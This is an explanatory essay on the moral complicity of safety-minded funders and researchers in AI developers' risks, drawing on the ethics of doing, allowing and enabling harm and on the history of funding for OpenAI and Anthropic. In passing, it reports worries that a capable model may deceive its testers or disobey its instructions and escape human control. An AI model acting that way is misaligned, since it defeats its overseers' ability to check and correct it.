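# Complicity of safety-motivated funders and researchers in the risks AI developers impose

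## What is the complicity argument, and why does it matter?

The complicity argument is that people who fund, advise or work for the companies building the most capable AI models share responsibility for the risks those companies create, and therefore owe the rest of the world more than an uninvolved person does. These companies, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The argument mainly concerns their safety-motivated supporters, the researchers and philanthropists who believe that advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity and who gave a developer their money or work in the hope of making that less likely.

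Suppose Ruth and Daniel each have $1 million to give away. Ruth has never been involved with an AI company. Daniel helped fund one in its early years because he wanted careful people among those building the technology. Both now think AI could cause a catastrophe, and both also care about protecting children from malaria with cheap bed nets. Most people would let Ruth choose between the two causes, but it is less clear that Daniel has the same choice. If he did nothing wrong, he is as free as Ruth. But if his money helped build something that endangers everyone, he may have a duty to spend the $1 million on reducing that danger, which he would not meet by buying bed nets, even though they would save children.

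People in Daniel's position have worried about this. William Saunders, who spent three years on the OpenAI teams that worked on controlling future AI, has written about imagining himself as a physicist who joins the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler, then watches Hiroshima burn knowing that he had "some small share of the responsibility". In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why he moved from a large grantmaker to an AI developer even though he thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important role in human extinction or disempowerment. He thinks everyone who chooses to work there should face this.

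### Doing harm and allowing it

In one case, you push a man's head under water and he drowns. In another, he is already in deep water and cannot swim, you do not throw him the life preserver at your feet, and he drowns. He would have lived in both cases if you had acted differently, but most people see a moral difference between them. In *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement*, Woollard (2010) states the common view that, other things being equal, killing is worse than letting die.

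Philosophers often describe the difference as one between a negative duty not to harm others and a positive duty to help them or protect them from harm. Most non-consequentialists, who think that more than outcomes can make an act right or wrong, hold that negative duties are stricter. Philippa Foot and Warren Quinn, whose views the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out, traced this to rights, since a right against interference is harder to override than a right to aid. In Foot's example, a judge can frame and execute an innocent man to prevent a riot that will kill five people. She thought that he must not do it. For a donor, this means that the duty to help usually ends when helping would require too great a sacrifice, but avoiding such a sacrifice is seldom an excuse for harming people.

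Quinn also tried to explain why the priority runs this way. If other people could rightly injure or kill me whenever they stood to gain more than I stood to lose, my body would not be mine in any interesting sense. It would belong to the community, to be used as the overall balance of interests required. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this does not single out anything special about negative rights, since giving priority to some arbitrary set of rights would also leave me a say over something. Woollard argues more modestly that the harms we would do are generally easier to notice than the harms we would merely allow. A driver can be expected to look before backing out of the driveway, but nobody can be alert to every harm they might prevent. This is a sensible point about ordinary carelessness, but it has little force against safety-motivated supporters, who had thought about the dangers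 of AI longer than almost anyone. A stricter duty for them therefore has to rest on something like Quinn's rights.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, deny that the difference between killing and letting die matters in itself, since the man in the water dies either way. Their best-known case comes from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones comes in meaning to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought that Smith behaved no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Quinn replied that the distinction concerns how much justification an act needs. Since neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, the case cannot test that distinction.

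Frances Kamm's example seems to me a better test of whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. A trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it towards five others. If doing harm were no worse than allowing it, either choice would be permissible. Yet it seems clear that she must not turn the trolley.

A strict consequentialist will therefore tell both Ruth and Daniel to give where the money does the most good. Daniel's history might matter as evidence, because he may know people in the industry or have learned something about what works there, but it gives him no extra obligation.

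### Imposing a risk

The harm at issue, that advanced AI could wipe people out, is so far only a possibility, so the relevant idea is risk imposition. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) defines this as creating or raising the likelihood of something bad happening to someone else. The paper discusses a friend who plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep. The gun does not fire and you never find out, but your friend has still wronged you. So a developer could also wrong people even if its AI turns out to be harmless.

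Their own explanation of the wrong is domination, meaning that your safety depends on another person's will, which you have no means of checking. One of their cases is Chandler, Arizona, where Google tested self-driving taxis on public streets and a car nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His parents complained that nobody had asked them. On this account, even a conscientious AI company that can gamble with other people's lives on its own judgement has, like a kind master, a power over them that it should not have.

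Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, notes that many philosophers accept a right against exposure to risk and that attempts to spell it out run into notorious puzzles. The right must sometimes give way, or nobody could drive to work, but no moral theory has a clean rule for when. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), even a simple probability threshold is hard to defend, because a tradition that counts stealing a penny as a violation of rights has no obvious place for a minimum. Philosophers do recognise a handful of conditions that usually count in favour of an imposed risk: the people exposed consent, they get a fair share of the benefits, the probability is low, and whoever creates the risk takes reasonable precautions.

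Critics think that frontier AI fails on all four. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, said in February 2026 that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026). Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to bring the dangers of AI to wide attention, rejects the comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He now likens developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a fatal condition. The condition is ageing and disease, which will otherwise kill everyone now alive.

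The critics' strongest argument concerns consent. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the head of the AI company, the driver asks his passengers first. Häggström wants democratic consent from well-informed voters, in elections where AI risk is a central issue. He does not require everyone to agree, since giving each of eight billion people a veto would stop nearly every large project. Defenders can answer that hardly any technology has ever had this kind of democratic consent, but very few technologies could kill everyone. Without consent, the case for imposing the risk depends more heavily on the other three conditions.

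Traffic is the usual model of how shared benefits can justify imposing risk. I may expose you to the risk of my driving because you may expose me to the risk of yours, and the arrangement leaves us both better off. Douglas et al. (2025) separate the people who decide on an AI risk from those who benefit and those who are exposed, and ask whether anyone bears the consequences without a say. With frontier AI, a few companies make the decisions that expose everybody to risk.

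Bostrom's answer is that everybody could also benefit, and enormously. He supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. The rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of some 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, then launching raises average life expectancy whenever

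(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever *x* is below about 97%. The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to everyone's life, the limit would fall to a third. It would also differ a good deal between people: about 67% for someone with 10 years left, and 22% for a child with 70. So even on Bostrom's own terms the grandparents are getting a better bargain than the grandchildren. He also leaves out future generations on purpose, and counting them would make extinction far worse.

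Bostrom's case does not require a low probability of extinction, but Häggström's depends on that probability, and he puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for AI. Häggström warns that even this limit would be dangerous if each company applied it separately to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct by the thirty-fifth release.

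Saunders would set a much stricter standard. He thinks that a 1-in-1,000 chance of doom was probably too much even for the first atomic test, and that nobody should impose a significant risk without overwhelming evidence that the benefits outweigh it, perhaps by ten to one. At a 10% risk of annihilation, Bostrom's assumptions easily exceed that ratio, with an expected gain of 1,224 years per person against an expected loss of four. The disagreement is therefore about evidence. Saunders wants independent review and equal rigour in assessing benefits and risks, which nobody can yet provide for a predicted 1,400-year life.

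That leaves precaution. The forum thread *Risks and impositions* quotes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon on why we allow dangerous projects. People injured by a project have a reason to reject any rule that permitted it, but others have a reason to reject a rule so strict that they lose the benefits, so the compromise is to require a certain level of care. As evidence of care, developers can point to their tests of new models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make weapons, and to their written rules about what they will release. Häggström, writing in August 2025, grants that no model had yet caused a society-wide disaster, but he gives three reasons to doubt that the tests are enough: no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, a capable model may deceive its testers, and the testers have to run the model inside the company before they know whether it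 is safe.

I think the surgery comparison ignores the patient's consent. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult without asking does wrong even when the operation is in that person's interest. If Bostrom's numbers are right, the gamble would be good for most people now alive, but that alone does not give a private company the right to take it for them. His numbers also do not justify racing, since in his models some delay is often best when the initial risk is high.

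### The argument in five steps

With these pieces the complicity argument runs as follows.

1. Frontier developers wrongfully impose a grave risk on other people.
2. Safety-motivated supporters contribute to this, with money, work, advice or their good name.
3. Contributing to a wrong is more than failing to prevent it.
4. Supporters are therefore under stricter duties concerning this risk than bystanders are.
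5. Those duties change what supporters should put first when they decide where their money and work go.

The second premise is partly an empirical claim, since a grant to a developer might have sped up its work, made it safer, or changed nothing. A consequentialist would reject the third premise. Others may doubt it too, because much of what supporters did looks like enabling harm (supplying the means for it or removing an obstacle to it), and philosophers disagree about whether enabling harm counts as doing it or allowing it.

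The step to the fifth premise is less secure than it looks, because a negative duty only requires Daniel not to harm people. He can comply by giving the company nothing more, even if he then spends his $1 million on bed nets. The argument supports directing the money towards AI risk only if his past contributions leave him with something to repair.

The whole argument depends on premise 1, however, because complicity is responsibility for one's own part in a wrong that someone else commits. The person or body that commits the main wrong is called the principal, which here is the developer. If I lend my neighbour a ladder knowing that he will use it to burgle a house, I am complicit in the burglary, but if he only wants to clean his gutters, there is no wrong for me to be complicit in. So if developers do no wrong in imposing the risk, Daniel cannot be complicit in it, however much he gave.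 He might still deserve criticism for recklessness if he believed at the time that they were doing wrong, but that would be a judgement on him and would not mean that he owed anyone anything.

Premise 1 could be false because the risk is small, or because something justifies a large risk. It could also be true of one developer and false of another. Carlsmith thinks that private companies should not have the power to expose all of humanity to such a danger, and that the medical and economic benefits do not currently justify building superintelligence. The only viable justification he sees is that somebody else may build it anyway. He writes that a wiser world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to try. But he does not think it follows that Anthropic should shut down on its own in this world. Someone who agrees with him can accept most of the critics' case against the industry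 and still deny that Anthropic is doing wrong by staying in it.

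## What money and people did safety-motivated supporters give to AI developers?

Safety-motivated supporters gave OpenAI about a fifth of the donations it received in its first four years. They also led Anthropic's first two investment rounds. Several of the people who built the two companies came from the same circles as these supporters. Much of this is public because the supporters explained what they were doing.

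### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, split evenly over three years. OpenAI was then a non-profit little more than a year old. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Forethought's short biography *Joe Carlsmith* notes that Open Philanthropy has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

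Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) sets out the terms. OpenAI could spend the money as it liked, and most of its work at the time was on advancing the state of the art in AI. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy received no shares. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this arrangement instead.

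Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but it wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations outside universities and government that were openly trying to build transformative AI, its term for AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. It hoped to use the partnership to get more safety research done at OpenAI. It also expected the partnership to make such research more respectable elsewhere and improve career prospects for people who wanted to do it. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment (getting AI to do what its makers intend), serious study of future policy problems, and good basic research.

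The grant was much larger than any other that Open Philanthropy had made to reduce risks from AI, and Open Philanthropy expected readers to be surprised. It explained that it was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on risk and did not advance the technology. The seat would therefore be worth most if OpenAI succeeded in building very capable AI. Open Philanthropy did not include speeding up AI among its reasons for the grant.

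Open Philanthropy also published some reservations. OpenAI had stressed at its launch that AI should be distributed as widely as possible, and Open Philanthropy worried that some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 it knew of no clear disagreement with OpenAI's leaders, although it expected some in future. In a footnote, it said it disliked supplying too much of any organisation's budget, partly because people might then see Open Philanthropy as "more responsible for [the organisation's] actions than we want to be". It was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding because OpenAI had other large sources of income.

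According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), donors had given OpenAI about $137 million by the end of its fourth year, roughly a third of it from Elon Musk. If Open Philanthropy had paid all three instalments of its $30 million grant by then, it had supplied 22% of the total, or about two-thirds of what Musk gave.

Open Philanthropy disclosed close personal ties as well. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had singled out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers. It did not name the advisers it had relied on, who may have included Amodei and Christiano.

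Open Philanthropy promised informal reviews each year and a deeper one before any renewal. The main test would be whether OpenAI was "a significant positive force" for reducing the risks, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. In 2019, while the grant was running, OpenAI moved its work into a company that could take investment and pay limited profits, controlled by the non-profit's board. Karnofsky stayed on that board until 2021.

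### Investments in DeepMind and Anthropic

The safety-minded investor Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, had backed an AI developer well before 2017. He was sceptical about the dangers of AI until March 2009, when he spent four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded an institute to study them. By his account in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he went on to put more than $100 million into over 100 companies, hoping to steer AI towards safety. He wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", so that companies that were going to raise money anyway would get it from people who worried about the risks.

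DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, was among the first of these companies, and Tallinn served on its board. He has said that his fund missed the first investment round, joined the next two and ended up owning about 1% of the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $650 million, according to Greylock's *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*. At that price, a 1% stake would have been worth $6.5 million.

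Accounts differ on whether Tallinn also funded OpenAI. Fortune (2020) called him an early backer. Semafor reported that he offered to pay for safety research there and met regularly with Dario Amodei and others, but never put money in. Semafor's account is more likely to be right, since it is more detailed and Tallinn was interviewed for the article.

In late 2020 the Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, report that they left partly because they thought OpenAI was becoming too commercial and neglecting safety. Tallinn got in touch as soon as he heard. On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced its first large investment round, of $124 million, led by Tallinn. Other investors included Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research,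 a foundation. Anthropic did not say how much each had invested, but Tallinn presumably put in much less than the full amount, given his total investment in all his companies.

Anthropic told these investors and the public that it would build large models. In its announcement, it promised research on making AI systems steerable, interpretable (so that people can see how they reach their answers) and robust. But Dario Amodei also described the goal as "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", which Anthropic would then deploy.

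At the time, Tallinn was glad to have a developer that concentrated on safety, but he also called it "proliferation" because another competitor might speed everyone up. He did not take a board seat himself but argued for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whom he trusted to represent his worries.

Anthropic raised $580 million in its second round, in 2022, nearly five times as much as in the first. It had around 40 staff at the time. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round. Two of his senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, took part, as did Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. FTX invested $500 million, about 71% of what Anthropic raised in the two rounds. Bankman-Fried had backed several efforts to reduce the danger from AI, so he belongs among the safety-motivated investors, but Anthropic's announcement did not include his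 reasons for this investment.

FTX collapsed later that year. Its stake in Anthropic, about 7.8% according to the American Bankruptcy Institute, passed to the administrators of the bankruptcy, who sold it in two parts in 2024:

- In March they agreed to sell two-thirds of it, 29.5 million shares, to 24 buyers for $884 million. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* names an Abu Dhabi investment company as the largest buyer, at $500 million. Jane Street, a trading firm where Bankman-Fried had once worked, paid $100 million.
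- They later sold the remaining 15 million shares for $452 million. The largest buyer was the venture capital firm G Squared, as reported by Patrick, in *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*.

The administrators therefore got back about $1.3 billion for FTX's $500 million, the largest early investment from the safety-minded group, and the proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers. The buyers, who had bid for the stake in a bankruptcy sale, did far better. Just before Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026) described what they stood to gain.

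By then Tallinn had publicly turned against his own strategy. In spring 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Anthropic did not sign, and one of its founders said that it never signs petitions. "Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor. He still considered Anthropic by far the most safety-conscious developer he knew, but he was not sure that it or anyone else should be building such dangerous systems.

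The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that in 2024 the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic venture of eBay's founder, bought a stake in Anthropic with the explicit goal of holding the company to its ethical commitments.

Moskovitz, who paid for most of Open Philanthropy's giving, fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business. He was also a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a *New York Times* passage describing his position on the day of Anthropic's listing. He said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. In early 2025 the couple had moved their Anthropic shares, now worth billions of dollars, to a non-profit so that they would not profit personally from selling them. Their spokesman would not name the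 non-profit.

Much larger investors had backed Anthropic well before it went public. Amazon and Google promised it up to $6 billion between them in the autumn of 2023 alone. The day after the listing, their combined stakes were worth about $316 billion, compared with $142 billion for the seven founders, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Each founder held about $20 billion in shares and had sold another $280 million worth in the offering. All seven have pledged 80% of their Anthropic shares to philanthropy, worth about $114 billion at that day's price, but the pledges are not legally binding.

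### The people who went to work there

Fear of AI helped OpenAI recruit from the start. Many of the leading researchers it wanted worried about existential risk (human extinction or something comparably bad), and a non-profit with a public mission appealed to them. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that co-founder Greg Brockman offered ten researchers far less than Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted.

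Their work varied. Christiano worked on safety at OpenAI, as William Saunders later did. Dario Amodei did safety research too, but people familiar with OpenAI told Semafor that he also pushed forward the large language models that eventually became ChatGPT. That was capabilities work, whatever his reasons. When he left, he was vice-president of research and Daniela Amodei was vice-president of safety and policy, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them in starting and running Anthropic, which is also an AI developer.

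The list of earlier research that Anthropic published in 2021 includes both kinds of work by the group. It lists GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, and the scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. Both helped developers build more capable models. It also includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems might cause accidents, and research on working out what happens inside a neural network.

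Learning from human preferences, also on the list, is harder to classify, because safety work is defined by its purpose and capabilities work by its effect, and this research can fit both definitions. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Researchers worked on this partly to make AI do what people want, which is a safety aim, but it also makes a chatbot much more useful. In 2022 Anthropic described using related methods to make its models both "helpful and harmless".

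Karnofsky's move was the clearest case of someone going from funder to developer. After leaving Open Philanthropy, he was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and in January 2025 he joined Anthropic. He was already married to Daniela Amodei, its president. The company did not announce his appointment, and Mathews and Goldman reported it the following month. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, his job is to help design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of increasingly powerful models, and to prepare for much more advanced AI. This is safety work, although it consists of policy writing and planning rather than research on the models.

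Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025. He had worked at Open Philanthropy since the beginning of 2019, and came to lead a team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive, how fast it might change the world and how dangerous it might be. He joined Anthropic to work on Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and behaviour the company wants its AI model to have. Carlsmith wrote that this might be the best way for him to help the arrival of advanced AI go well, and that he wanted to see first-hand how a developer works after years of writing about it from a distance.

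Carlsmith also questioned whether the job would do much for safety, since most of the danger that AI will escape human control may come from models that disobey their instructions, and better instructions would not help with those. He gave this concern some weight but still thought the work was worth trying, partly because a model could cause a catastrophe while obeying badly chosen instructions.

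So many safety researchers have gone to Anthropic that Carlsmith saw their concentration there as a reason not to join. People who work together may start to think alike or become less willing to criticise their employer, and they might do more good spread across governments, non-profits and other companies. He accepted that he was adding to the problem, but he thought Anthropic was the best place for him to do this particular job and that having many colleagues with the same concerns had benefits.

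### Kinds of support

These forms of support often came together, as when Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI came with a board seat for Karnofsky. But they involve different acts, and a person can be responsible for one without being responsible for the others.

| Kind of support | Example | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Open Philanthropy recommends $30 million for OpenAI | March 2017 |
| Share purchase | Tallinn leads Anthropic's first large investment round | May 2021 |
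| Capabilities job | Dario Amodei works on large language models at OpenAI | Until late 2020 |
| Safety job | Carlsmith joins Anthropic to work on Claude's constitution | November 2025 |
| Board seat | Karnofsky serves on OpenAI's board | 2017 to 2021 |
| Outside advice | Tallinn argues for Muehlhauser as a member of Anthropic's board | Around 2021 |

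## Is supporting a developer doing harm, enabling it or allowing it?

Giving money to an AI company falls between doing and allowing any harm that results. In the usual example, a person does harm by holding a drowning man's head under water and allows it by not throwing him a life preserver. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was a deliberate act, but any harm would come from what other people later did with the money, including training models.

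Philosophers have mostly discussed this middle ground using examples with boulders, nets and carts. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland's *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (2014) adapts four cases from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. In each, a cart injures Tom, who is sitting at the bottom of a hill.

- Push: the cart is standing at the top of the hill. John pushes it, and it rolls down into Tom.
- Stayback: the cart is already rolling. John could put a rock in its way but does not.
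- Interpose: the cart has started rolling by accident, and Tom could still get clear. John puts down a rock, which blocks Tom's escape.
- Remove: the cart is rolling towards a rock that would stop it. John takes the rock away.

Philosophers agree that John does harm in Push and allows it in Stayback, but they disagree about Interpose and Remove. Quinn and Bennett would say he does harm in both, because he acts. Foot asked whether a person had started the harmful sequence or kept it going. On her view, John merely allows the harm in Remove, since the cart was coming anyway.

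In *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016), Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland add a third category, enabling harm, to doing and allowing harm. They sort cases with two tests, which Woollard (2019) sets out in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*. The first is relevant action, which asks whether we explain John's part in Tom's injury by something he did or only by something he failed to do. The second is a complete causal process, an unbroken chain from the action to the injury. In Push, John pushes a cart into Tom. This passes both tests, because John's energy travels through the cart to Tom, so he does harm. In Stayback, John fails to stop a cart that is already rolling towards Tom. This passes neither test, so he allows harm. In Remove, John takes away a rock that would have stopped the cart. This is a relevant action, but his energy goes into the rock and not the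 cart, so no unbroken chain runs from him to Tom, and he enables harm.

Suppose we change Remove so that the cart is standing at the top of the hill with a rock under its wheel, and John takes the rock away. Barry and Øverland think that there is now a complete causal process, unlike in the original case, because John has released the energy stored in the cart. So it matters to them whether the cart was already moving. OpenAI resembled the moving cart when Open Philanthropy made its grant, since it was more than a year old and had other large donors. Anthropic in early 2021 is a harder case. It had a staff and a plan, but it needed a great deal of money to build the large models it wanted, so an investor who supplied the money looks rather like someone removing the rock. The comparison is imperfect because a company, unlike a cart, can decide not to go ahead even once it has the money.

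Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, gives an example closer to funding than the rock is. If a rich country sells arms to a dictatorship, which uses them to terrorise its population, the rich country contributes to the harm by enabling it. Barry thinks that knowingly giving others the means of doing harm is a particularly bad way to contribute to it. A grant to a developer also supplies means, but the developer is not trying to terrorise anyone, and the money can pay for harmless things too. The rich country also knows what the regime is like, whereas Open Philanthropy saw a danger and hoped that its involvement would reduce it.

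### How bad is enabling?

Samuel Rickless thinks that enabling harm is morally equivalent to allowing it, which is the view that suits supporters best. In one of his cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more arrive who will die without it. The doctor unplugs the first patient to save the five. Although the doctor acts and the patient dies, this looks more like choosing whom to save than like killing. If Rickless is right about enabling in general, enabling a developer is no worse than failing to prevent the harm. The complicity argument would then fail for anyone who only enabled a developer, and Daniel would be as free as Ruth.

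Jeff McMahan treats many of these cases as doing harm. In one of his examples, described in Woollard's survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a man jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has put there. If the man's enemy pulls the net away, the enemy harms him. But if the firefighter moves the net to catch other people, she merely allows him to die. McMahan's explanation is that the net was hers. He thinks that removing protection counts as merely allowing harm only if you provided the protection yourself, and it either still needs your help to work or has not yet begun to work.

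Rickless replies that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement. He thinks a passer-by who moved the net to save five people would be no worse than the firefighter. But this does not deal with the arms sale. The country selling the weapons may feel no malice towards the dictator's subjects and simply want the money, yet it still seems to have done something worse than a country that could have stopped the dictator and did not. So supplying the means of harm can be worse than allowing harm, even if Rickless is right about removing obstacles.

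Lippert-Rasmussen (2015), in *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?*, argues that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it. He relies partly on cases of self-defence and partly on cases where people reasonably believe that an obstacle to harm will stay in place. Suppose a family camps below a slope because a wall has always held back the rocks. Unlike someone who never built a wall there, someone who knocks it down ruins a plan the family had good reason to make. This point about reliance has little bearing on the 2017 grant, since nobody was relying on OpenAI to be short of money. It would count more heavily against an employee who helped a developer abandon a published safety rule that governments or customers were relying on.

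Barry and Øverland have a more general reason for treating enabling harm as more serious than allowing it, which they call giving rise to cost. Someone in desperate need because of what you did can tell you, in Barry's words, "I would be doing just fine if you were not around". A drowning man cannot say this to a bystander, because he would be drowning anyway. They conclude that people must accept a greater sacrifice to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and a greater one still to avoid doing it, since those who do harm have more control over whether anyone gets hurt. If enough other people would have caused the harm anyway, a contributor does not give rise to cost. Barry thinks the contributor's duty is then weaker, but still much stricter than that of someone who was never involved.

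Even if such cases belong in a separate category, they may not differ in moral weight. Matthew Hanser also separates them, calling them cases of preventing people from being saved. But he thinks doing this is no worse than allowing harm, other things being equal, unless the victim needs something that does not belong to the person who takes it away.

Ownership is also central to Woollard's criticism of the three-way distinction. In her example, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and a parked car would stop it. Bob drives the car away and Victor dies. Barry and Øverland say Bob enables the harm, whoever owns the car. Woollard thinks he does harm if the car is Victor's and merely allows it if the car is his own. If a snake had bitten Bob and he had to reach a hospital at once, she thinks he could take his own car but not Victor's.

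Barry agrees that taking Victor's car is worse, but he does not think this makes it a different kind of act. Letting someone die when you could easily save him is much worse than letting him die when saving him would mean losing both legs, but both are cases of allowing. Barry wants to sort acts by plain facts first and consider property rights afterwards. This is a reasonable way to classify acts, but it means that calling a grant "enabling" does not settle how bad it was.

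On Woollard's account, Daniel's gift may be closer to doing harm than Bob's departure is, even if the $1 million was Daniel's own, as the car was Bob's. Bob only takes away a shield, while Daniel has given the company something it can use. Woollard thinks that the mere absence of a barrier usually falls outside the sequence that leads to harm, but a positive fact, such as money arriving in a developer's account, can be part of it.

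### The experiments

Barry and colleagues also studied how non-philosophers judge the four cart cases. They ran three experiments, each with 240 people in the United States recruited through MTurk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person took part in only one experiment and read only one case.

Every case had two versions, and 30 people read each version. In the culpable version, John knows what will happen to Tom and could easily behave differently. In the innocent version, he does not know and nobody could expect him to.

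In the first experiment, people had to call the case either "doing harm" or "allowing harm". In the second, they could also choose "enabling harm". In the third, they rated how much they agreed that John should compensate Tom, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (fully).

| Case | John | Chose "doing" from two labels | Chose "enabling" from three labels | Average agreement that he should compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
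| Push | Culpable | 83% | 13% | 6.17 |
| Push | Innocent | 57% | 53% | 4.87 |
| Stayback | Culpable | 10% | 20% | 4.27 |
| Stayback | Innocent | 7% | 17% | 2.63 |
| Interpose | Culpable | 60% | 53% | 6.00 |
| Interpose | Innocent | 40% | 77% | 2.60 |
| Remove | Culpable | 63% | 37% | 5.87 |
| Remove | Innocent | 20% | 63% | 2.50 |

People were divided over Interpose and Remove when they had only two labels to choose from. When they could also choose "enabling", it was the most popular answer for both, although it beat "doing" by only one vote in the culpable version of Remove.

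The compensation ratings matter most for AI supporters because they concern what someone owes afterwards. People treated enabling like doing when John was culpable, and like allowing when he was innocent. When he knew what he was doing, they agreed almost as strongly that he should pay for removing the rock (5.87) as for pushing the cart (6.17), and much less strongly that he should pay for standing back (4.27). When he was innocent, they agreed about as much for removing the rock (2.50) as for standing back (2.63), and more for pushing the cart (4.87).

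If these judgements carry over to AI, what Daniel owes depends largely on whether he was culpable. But he does not fit either version of John. Safety-motivated supporters like Daniel knew more about the danger than almost anyone, so they cannot claim John's innocent ignorance, and they gave their support to reduce that danger. Barry and colleagues did not test a closer case, in which John knows that Tom is there and moves the rock because he believes, perhaps wrongly, that this will give Tom a better chance.

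Another problem is that participants seem to have used "enabling" partly as a gentler word for causing an accident. Over half of those who read the innocent version of Push chose it, although John had pushed the cart straight into Tom, which is plainly doing harm on Barry and Øverland's tests. The second experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary people share Barry and Øverland's category. The compensation ratings avoid this problem because the people who gave them did not have to choose a label.

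The groups were also small. Barry and colleagues found no significant difference between the ratings for culpable pushing and culpable removing, but the answers varied enough that the real gap could have been as large as about 0.9 points on the seven-point scale.

Even a much bigger survey could only measure what people think. That is useful, because most defenders of the difference between doing and allowing claim to be describing common sense. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, common intuitions about particular cases can be wrong. The cart cases also leave out much of what makes AI difficult. Tom's injury is certain and John acts alone, whereas a donor to a developer adds to a risk that hundreds of other people are also creating.

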